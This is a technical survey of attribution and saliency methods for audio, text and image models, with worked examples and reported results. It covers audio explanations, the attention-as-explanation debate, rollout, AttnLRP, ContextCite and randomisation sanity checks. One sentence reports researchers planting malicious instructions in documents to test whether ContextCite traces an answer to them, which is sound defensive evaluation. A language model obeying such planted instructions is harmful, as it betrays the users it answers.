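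Mishra and colleagues also cut 1.6-second excerpts into 24 blocks of time and frequency to explain a neural network. On average, the three highest-scored blocks contained 46.5% of the points that a gradient-based map highlighted. Three blocks would contain about 12.5% if those points were spread evenly, so the two methods agreed to some extent. In some excerpts, however, the share was below 10%. The chosen blocks also changed between runs, because SLIME removes pieces at random. Using 10,000 altered copies made the choice more stable but took about five minutes per explanation, and they considered 1,000 a good compromise.

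The choice of filler for the hidden parts of a clip matters as much as it does for images. Silence is a poor way to represent missing evidence when a model treats silence as a cue, as a deepfake detector might. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* that SLIME's explanations of a singing detector depend on the filler. Quiet noise is a reasonable second filler to try.

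A block of a spectrogram can still mix a voice with its accompaniment. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) instead uses source separation, which splits a recording into tracks such as voice and drums. It applies LIME to whole tracks and plays back the highest-scoring ones. Four tracks have only 16 on-off combinations, so the software could try them all. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), a longer paper on the method, reports that it could explain the odd behaviour of a deliberately confused model.

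That paper also acknowledges that audioLIME can identify the voice as important without showing whether its pitch, rhythm or words mattered. Parekh and colleagues add that the method needs sources known in advance, which street noise lacks. The separation is also imperfect. If some of the drums leak into the voice track, the voice may get credit for them.

### Explanations to listen to

Listen to Interpret, the method of Parekh and colleagues, learns its own parts. It first analyses the training recordings with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two tables:

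X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a sound pattern, a fixed set of strengths across the frequencies. Each row of H gives the loudness of one pattern over time. A second network, the interpreter, computes H for a new recording from the classifier's hidden layers. It is trained mainly to make WH reconstruct the recording and to make a simple layer on top of H reproduce the classifier's output. To explain a decision, the method multiplies each pattern's overall activation by its weight for the chosen class, keeps the patterns above a threshold, and turns them back into sound.

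The test used ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 clips of 50 types of environmental sound. Removing the selected patterns lowered the classifier's probability for its chosen class by a median of 0.113 at the most inclusive threshold, while removing random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. But the interpreter's top class matched the classifier's on only 65.7% of clips, so the explanations for the rest came from a network that would have chosen a different class.

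Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dispense with the patterns. Their method, L-MAC, trains a network to read the classifier's hidden layers and draw a mask M, which keeps some cells of the spectrogram and removes others. The training minimises

λ₁ × error(kept part) − λ₂ × error(removed part) + penalty(M)

where "error" measures how far the classifier's output on that part is from its original decision, and the penalty favours small masks. The kept part should therefore preserve the decision and the removed part should not.

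On noisy ESC-50 clips, the classifier was more confident on the part L-MAC kept than on the whole clip in 36% of cases, compared with 8.5% for Grad-CAM. L-MAC is trained on an objective close to this measure, which partly explains its lead. The classifier gave its original answer on the kept part only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM, so even L-MAC's masks often left out something the classifier needed.

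Paissan and colleagues then fine-tuned L-MAC to make its output resemble the original recording more closely. Fifteen listeners found the resulting explanations of mixed recordings slightly more plausible, with ratings rising from 64.0 to 66.7 out of 100. However, the explanations became less faithful by one measure. On a larger set of mixtures, the share of clips on which the kept part raised the classifier's confidence fell from 61% to 38%.

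Turning a masked spectrogram back into sound is also difficult, because a spectrogram shows the magnitude of each frequency but omits its phase, or position in its cycle. Both methods reuse the phase of the original recording. If two sounds have magnitudes of 3 and 4 in the same cell and are a quarter of a cycle apart, the mixture has a magnitude of 5 and a phase that matches neither, so even a well-placed mask will distort the sound it keeps. The overlap between windows also lets some energy leak back into cells that the mask had emptied. A mel spectrogram is even harder to convert, because it has merged frequencies that the conversion would need to separate. L-MAC therefore masks the full spectrogram and recomputes the mel version for the classifier. A later version, *LMAC-TD* (2024), generates the waveform directly to improve the sound.

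A listener may mistake one of these artefacts, such as a warble, for something the classifier used. The classifier may also react to the artefact, as it may to the covering square in an occlusion map, and this can distort the test's result. Parekh and colleagues warn of such unpredictable effects and report medians to limit the influence of extreme cases. Their random removals are a useful control, but an imperfect one if the random patterns were quieter and left fewer artefacts.

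### A classifier that used inaudible sound

Listening can't reveal a cue that people can't hear. *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) investigated classifiers with some of the best reported results on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 music excerpts in ten genres. The classifiers used scattering features, which record the output of a bank of filters over time. In the simplest version, 12 of the 85 filters were centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing.

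The researchers first trained a decision tree on those 12 features alone. They then filtered out sound below 20 Hz from the full classifier's test recordings, after checking that they could not hear the difference. They used both a random split of the data and a stricter one, which removed 70 duplicate or distorted recordings and kept any artist from appearing in both the training and test sets. Random guessing would score 10%.

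| Test | Random split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|
| Full classifier, original recordings | 79.2% | 55.0% |
| Full classifier, sound below 20 Hz filtered out | 31.6% | 22.4% |
| Decision tree using only the 12 inaudible features | 60.4% | 22.5% |

The classifier clearly depended on inaudible sound, but results on the stricter split make that dependence harder to explain. On that split, the 12 features predicted genre poorly by themselves, yet filtering still lowered the full classifier's score by more than 30 points. Part of that drop may be because the filter produced feature values that did not appear in the training data.

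*Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019), a follow-up, tested 3,840 systems built from 12 feature sets, eight learning algorithms and 40 training samples. The same kind of filtering reduced the average recall of scattering-based systems by 41% to 57%, depending on the features. Average recall fell by no more than 4% with any other feature set. The filter is unlikely to have caused the larger drops by removing real musical evidence, such as the deep kick drums of hip-hop, because recall fell by only 5.5% for hip-hop but by 37.2% for jazz.

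The researchers found this shortcut by tracing which filters fed which features, without an attribution map. A map could have helped if it showed scores by frequency, including frequencies below 20 Hz. A listenable explanation would have sounded like silence, so it is worth plotting scores over the model's full frequency range before listening.

### Speech recognisers and audio-language models

Newer audio models produce text, so a map has to explain a particular word or answer. *Listening with Attention* (2026) ranks short stretches of speech by their importance to a speech recogniser. It then runs deletion and insertion tests, scored by transcript quality. The paper treats the results as supporting evidence for its maps, not as proof.

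A map can also be consistent without being faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined a fake-speech detector whose attention weights score the layers of a speech model. Average maps from two halves of the test data had a rank correlation of 0.999. The paper then compared each layer's weight with the rise in errors after removing that layer. The weights were trustworthy in only one of the two test domains.

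In models that take both sound and video, removing one input can understate its contribution, because the other input may make up for it. Suppose a word scores 5 with both inputs, 4 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing the sound first lowers the score by only 1, but removing it after the video lowers the score by 4. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) therefore checks attributions against both the effect of removing a single input and a SHAP-style average over both orders of removal. In this example, the average for sound is ½ × (1 + 4) = 2.5.

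In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on five audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. They built ten-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew when each one occurred, and asked yes-or-no questions about which sounds were present, in what order and how often. For each answer, they silenced half-second windows in random orders and computed SHAP scores for the difference between "yes" and "no". They called an answer grounded if the relevant sound's share of the total score was larger than its share of the scene's duration. For example, a two-second sound would need more than 20% of the score.

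By that standard, 67% to 73% of the models' wrong answers were grounded. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it. Their figures also imply that 69% to 73% of all answers were grounded, so a map that met the standard was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right.

The edited scenes are the stronger part of the test, because agreement with the known times measures plausibility. When an edit changed the correct answer, for example by removing a sound or reversing the order of two sounds, the models changed their answers in only 23% to 46% of cases. When an edit left the correct answer the same, they still changed 9% to 20% of their answers. Those harmless edits moved the share of the score on the relevant sound by about 0.1 on average. Morais and colleagues consider this small, but it is more than a third of the typical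 share. Because each map came from only about five random orders, they limit their claims to averages over thousands of questions. Fine-tuning one of these models to put higher scores on the relevant sound would mostly target something it already did right, and the misinterpretation would remain.

The same weakness affects attempts to automate the listening. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for shortcuts by silencing the low-scored parts of each recording and having six audio-language models describe what remains. Five of those six are the models that Morais and colleagues tested, so a person should still check the descriptions against the sound.

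## Computing a map for a text model

Text already comes in units that people understand, so the engineer doesn't have to design segments, as they would for audio. But words change each other's meaning, and the score of one word can depend heavily on how the attribution method treats the words around it.

### From tokens to word scores

A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A gradient method scores every one of those numbers, and the engineer has to combine the scores for each token into a single score.

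Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 2) and the gradient is (2, −1). Gradient times input gives 2 and −2, which add to 0. Adding the absolute values of the gradient instead gives 3. The signed sum shows the direction of a token's effect and preserves completeness in integrated gradients, but it can hide a token whose contributions cancel, as they do here. The unsigned sum shows only that the output is sensitive to the token.

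When a word is split into several tokens, adding their signed scores keeps the total unchanged. Averaging is safer for unsigned scores, because adding them inflates the scores of rare words, which are split into more tokens.

A further problem with using integrated gradients on text is that the method averages gradients at inputs the model never received in training. The baseline is often a vector of zeros, and the points on the line between it and a real embedding don't correspond to any word.

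### What removing a word means

Perturbation methods have to remove words, and there are several ways to remove "bad" from "The film was not bad". Deleting it leaves an unfinished sentence and, in a longer text, shifts the position of every later word. Masking keeps the positions but puts a special token in place of the word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the token for an unknown word. *AtMan* (2023) leaves the word in the text and suppresses other tokens' attention to it. Replacing "bad" with "good" keeps the sentence natural, but the score then measures the effect of "bad" compared with "good", not with no word at all. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase of the whole sentence as a possible comparison.

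As with covered images, a model may react to the damage as well as to the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict what happens when someone removes parts of the input, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of removal. Many classifiers fail the second condition because they were trained only on complete sentences. Fine-tuning on text with randomly masked words would help, and one of three emerging approaches that Madsen and colleagues describe is to design models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. For debugging, the drawback of fine-tuning is that it changes the model the engineer set out to explain.

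### Sharing the credit for "not bad"

Even with a perfect way to remove words, the credit may be hard to divide. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the output drops when only that word is removed. Without "not", the output falls from 1 to −1, so "not" gets 2. Without "bad", it falls from 1 to 0, so "bad" gets 1. These scores add up to 3, although the phrase raises the output by only 1 compared with no words. Leave-one-out counts the effect of combining the words twice, because removing either word destroys the combination.

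Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, avoid this by averaging over both orders of adding the words:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0 | 1 |
| "bad", then "not" | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

The scores now add up to 1, but "bad" gets 0 even though the positive result needs both words. Its two effects cancel because it lowers the score by 1 when alone and raises it by 1 after "not". The interaction, which is the part of the result that neither word produces alone, is 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2. Shapley values give each word half of that, so "not" gets 0 + 1 = 1 and "bad" gets −1 + 1 = 0. A reader who took the zero to mean that "bad" was irrelevant could delete it and lose the whole positive score.

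The score also depends on what replaces the removed word. If "good" replaces "bad", and the model scores "not good" at −1, the leave-one-out score for "bad" rises from 1 to 2.

Exact Shapley values are as impractical for text as for pixels, since even a 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of words. LIME and SHAP sample the combinations instead, but *AtMan* estimates that they still need several hundred thousand runs, too many for a large language model.

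### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem like an alternative that needs no extra computation, because the model already produces them. In 2019, three papers tested whether these weights explain a model's decisions. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They used attention near the end to average the resulting vectors.

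Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention's ranking of the words with rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets and classes, the average correlation of attention with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and with leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. In simpler models that did not mix words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the mixing that Bastings and Filippova point out.

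They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling did have large effects in some cases, notably for patients whom a model had identified as diabetic from their hospital records, where a few words seemed to determine the prediction.

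Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a less demanding question, whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so that the averaged vector did not shrink in a way that never happened in training. In their recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of test documents kept the same label whether the highest-weighted sentence or a random one was removed.

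They also removed items in rank order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by the attention weights with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight ranking did. In models without such mixing, the weight ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

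Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text. The search instead chose new weights separately for each text, so there was no guarantee that any single model would produce them all. They add that attention may be one explanation without being the only one.

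Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. They first set all the attention weights equal. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so those datasets are of little use for testing whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without tampering. It varied a lot on one diabetes class, which makes the alternative weights found there less striking.

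For the third test, they trained a new model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On film reviews from IMDb, the adversary classified as well as the original with clearly different attention weights, but the difference was smaller than when Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text.

Finally, they gave several sets of attention weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1.

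| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most on three of the four tasks, and the adversary's weights usually did much worse. So trained attention contains information about which words matter for the task. But this tests whether the weights are useful to a different model, which doesn't show that they are faithful to the original one. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that, given the alternatives they found, anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious.

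The extent of the problem also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention weights can suggest words to test, but an engineer should not treat them as a faithful map until a removal test on that model supports them.

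### Attention rollout

Transformers have many attention layers, so the weights of any one layer refer to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. It averages the attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) to get one table of weights W per layer. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, through what is called a residual connection, so rollout assumes that half of each vector comes from attention and half carries straight over:

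A = ½W + ½I

Here I is the table that sends each token only to itself. Multiplying the tables for all the layers gives each input token's share of each final vector.

Suppose a text has two tokens. Token 1 attends only to itself, and token 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on token 1 and 0.2 on itself. If the residual connection and attention are weighted equally, token 2's vector after one layer is 0.4 from token 1 and 0.6 from token 2. After a second identical layer, token 1's share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and token 2's is 0.36.

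Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They masked each word in turn and compared the effects with the scores from the final layer. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a related method that treats the attention weights as pipe capacities, reached 0.70, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations for all three methods were only 0.09 to 0.14.

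Rollout is biased toward early tokens in models that generate text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example above, twelve identical layers would give token 1 a share of 99.8%, whatever that token was. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. Rollout also ignores the output, so its map is the same for "positive" and "negative". *AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative model answering questions about a text, where its average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method. These scores measure agreement with annotated evidence, and therefore plausibility. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors develop.

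### Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation can follow the whole calculation, but the rules described for image models don't cover the attention layer. For each token, that layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a raw attention score, uses softmax to turn the raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and multiplies those weights by the values. Both multiplications combine two computed quantities, but the older rules assume that one of them is a fixed weight.

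Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply the missing rules. For a product, half the relevance goes to each factor. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has relevance 2, the weight and the value each receive 1. The half that goes to the weight continues back through the softmax, where the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is a raw attention score, sᵢ is the weight that results from it, and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. The relevance that reaches the raw scores is again split evenly, this time between queries and keys. If there are two raw scores and both are 0, the softmax still gives each a weight of 0.5, but the rule passes no relevance back to them because the weights come from the softmax's default behaviour and not from the text. A hidden constant absorbs that relevance, so the tokens' relevance scores need not add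 up to the output.

In practice, AttnLRP is gradient times input with a modified backward pass (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, *Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026). It takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass, and the same pass also scores neurons inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues report that its maps are more faithful than those from competing methods on language models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

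The half-and-half rule has an awkward consequence when three quantities are multiplied. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Method | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half-and-half, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, with 0 for a missing number | 24 | 24 | 24 |
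| Shapley values, with 0 for a missing number | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Changing the order of multiplication swaps the scores of the first and last numbers, even though the answer stays the same. You et al. confirmed that this also happens in small trained networks that use a simplified form of attention.

They also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance to the values. On the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, mostly because of the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests. These results don't settle which is more faithful, since leave-one-out double-counts combinations, as it did with "not bad". A paper reporting "LRP" scores for a transformer should therefore say which rules it used. *Revisiting LRP* also points out that these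 methods give no relevance to the signals that encode each token's position, although word order can change a sentence's meaning.

### Which output to score in generated text

A classifier has a few outputs, but a language model scores every possible next token at every step. The simplest choice is to explain the score of one token, such as "wonderful" in "The film was wonderful". This works if a single word expresses the model's decision.

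To explain a whole answer, the engineer adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If removing a sentence from the prompt cuts the probability of "wonderful" from 0.6 to 0.06 and doesn't change the other words' probabilities, the total falls by log 10, or about 2.3. In a long answer, small changes in the probabilities of many unimportant words can add up to more than the change in the one that matters, so it is better to score only the tokens of the statement being explained.

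As with the husky and the wolf, scoring one answer against another is often more informative. Subtracting the raw score of "awful" from that of "wonderful" cancels much of the effect of words such as "film", which may make every adjective more likely. Arora and colleagues use such a difference as the target for the gradient methods they compare.

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the engineer also has to decide whether to keep that reasoning fixed when removing parts of the question. Keeping it fixed measures only the question's direct effect on the answer. For example, if the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", the model can copy the 12 from there, and removing the original figures from the question may hardly change the probability of the answer. To include the effect that passes through the reasoning, the engineer has to remove the figures and let the model reason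 again, several times, because its reasoning will vary from run to run.

### Finding the passages behind an answer

When a model answers from long documents, a score for each sentence or passage is easier to read and more useful than a score for every token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this context attribution and distinguishes the passages that caused a statement from those that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it. Debugging depends on finding the causes, but chatbots are trained to cite supporting passages.

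ContextCite finds the sentences in the context that led a language model to produce a given statement. It uses much the same procedure as LIME, but deletes random sets of sentences instead of hiding superpixels. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted. If p is the probability that the language model would produce the same statement from the remaining text, the linear model predicts log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

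The fitting method, lasso, sets most multipliers to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Random subsets also handle repeated information better than leave-one-out. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the output is 1 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Leave-one-out scores both sentences 0, much as an occlusion map can miss both dogs in an image that has two. With random subsets, the average output is 1 when a given sentence is present and ½ when it is absent, so each sentence scores ½.

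The linear model still can't represent interactions between words. For "not bad", an ordinary linear fit to all four cases gives 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad", the same as the Shapley values, but its predictions are wrong by 0.5 in every case. Checking the predictions on new random subsets can therefore reveal an interaction that the scores don't show.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out at finding the sentences whose removal made the statement less likely. Average attention weights came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini, so the 2019 warning about attention applies to transformers too. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the documents. When one changed the answer,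 ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The amount of computation differs enormously between methods. For one statement and a context of 98 sentences, it is roughly:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward pass |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes |
| Leave-one-out | 99 forward passes |
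| Exact Shapley values | 2⁹⁸ forward passes, or about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Forward passes need less memory than backward ones, which can matter more than speed when the context is long. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in several ways, including scoring the text in stages and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Smaller substitutes produced scores that matched the large model's less closely. That may be acceptable for narrowing down a long document, but the engineer should check the final candidates on the large model.

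### Images with text, and agreement between methods

Many language models also turn images into tokens, so the same calculations can score both images and words. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses AttnLRP's rules to score both kinds of token, as part of a method for reducing false statements while the model generates its answer. An image may supply hundreds of tokens and a question only ten, so comparing them by adding up unsigned scores favours the image, while averaging the scores can hide the one patch that decided the answer. Removing the whole image or the whole question is a useful check.

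Agreement between several attribution methods may not mean that a map is right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied the small language model GPT-2. They scored the model's internal features instead of words, using small classifiers trained to read sentiment from those features. For the non-linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "wonderful" or "awful". The attribution scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of that shift, and they did not reliably predict its direction. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explained the added classifier, while the test measured GPT-2's own output.

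They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores identified the affected features well above chance (0.79, where guessing gives 0.5). When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the result was close to chance, at 0.52. A map of words has a similar limitation, since it can score only the words that are present. An engineer who suspects that a model is reacting to a missing word can test this directly by adding the word and running the model again.

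## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

An engineer who uses a map to debug a model needs the map to reflect what the model learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two randomisation tests for this. Each compares the trained model's map with the map of a model that never learned the task. If the two maps look alike, the trained model's map depends little on what the model learned, so it can't help an engineer find out what went wrong in training.

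### The two tests

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. In the cascading version, this is done one layer at a time, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and moving down through the network. Layers already randomised stay random, so by the end no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, through 17 such steps. They also randomised each layer separately, keeping the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

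The second test shuffles the labels of the training examples, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In their hypothetical example, a map of a CT scan that stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses does not explain how the scans relate to the real diagnoses.

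The label test is a useful addition to the weight test, even though it needs a full training run and the weight test needs none. A network that has memorised shuffled labels has learned something about its images, so it is a closer match for the trained model than a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that locate and name objects.

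### Reading the similarity scores

Adebayo and colleagues compare maps with four measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the scores, from most negative to most positive |
| Unsigned rank correlation | The order of the scores by size, ignoring their signs |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Average level, contrast and pattern in small patches of the maps |
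| HOG (histograms of gradients) correlation | The directions of the edges in each part of the maps |

Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. To see what unrelated maps score, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

The signed and unsigned correlations can take opposite values. Suppose three pixels have scores of 3, −2 and 0 before randomisation and −3, 2 and 0 after it. The unsigned correlation is 1 and the signed one is −1.

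Cosine similarity is also unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores, because it can be high even when the maps disagree about which parts matter most. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank their pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which on its own would suggest that they failed the test. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

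*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a variant of LRP, after randomising the last three layers of the classifier VGG16. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. So when a paper reports a pass or a failure on just one measure, another measure might have given the opposite result.

### Which methods passed

Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues tested two small networks, one of them convolutional, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They used the small networks for the label test.

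| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each non-linear step on the way back through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply its map by a Grad-CAM map, and the combined map did not change with random weights either. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights.

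Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's. This may be the same kind of problem as the high cosine similarity in *qZACH-ViT*, since Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, but whether Grad-CAM passes then depends partly on the choice of measure.

Integrated gradients passes this test when the scores keep their signs but fails when the map shows only their magnitudes. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the unsigned correlation stayed high and the bird in one photograph remained visible. Sundararajan and Taly had already raised this point in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply also prints the sum of each map's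 scores beneath it. By completeness, that sum approximates the change in the class score, but software loses this information when it rescales every map to the same range for display.

### Outlines without training

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It has no training data and no model to explain, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some attribution maps. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer may accept it even though the program contains no information about birds.

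Untrained networks produce such outlines partly because they are convolutional. Suppose a network slides the random filter (−2, 1) along four pixels with brightness 1, 1, 5 and 5. The filter's outputs are −1, 3 and −5. The non-linear step replaces the negative outputs with zero, so the network's total output is 3, and only the two pixels beside the edge affect it. The gradient map is (0, −2, 1, 0), which marks the edge. Not every random filter would mark it, but a layer with many filters will usually include some that do.

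In methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the input also shapes the map. Black pixels score 0, so the map of a white MNIST digit on a black background always has the shape of the digit. To test this on photographs, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* multiplies each image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The two products still look alike because the image dominates both.

According to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), many methods that modify the backward pass fail because their relevances converge. Suppose a rule uses only positive weights, and each layer turns relevances (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). If it starts on the second, the result after three layers is (13, 14). The two maps are almost the same, so they hardly depend on what the upper layers computed. Methods that use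 the ordinary gradient, or that only run the model on altered inputs, do not have this problem.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these modified methods. It argues that their maps represent the information the model uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input, and notes that they have helped detect spurious correlations. But it acknowledges that randomizing a model's weights can drastically change its decision while leaving the map nearly identical. Such a map therefore can't show why the model made one decision rather than the other.

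### Can the task cause a failure?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original tasks were a poor choice. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network should highlight that digit, but so may a map of a random network that represents the image reasonably well. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

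They express this as confounding, because the task determines both what the model learns and which images the test uses. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t that could include the same image x:

Effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [map(x, model trained on t) − map(x, random model)]

The original test considers only one natural task, and the difference may be near zero there without being zero elsewhere.

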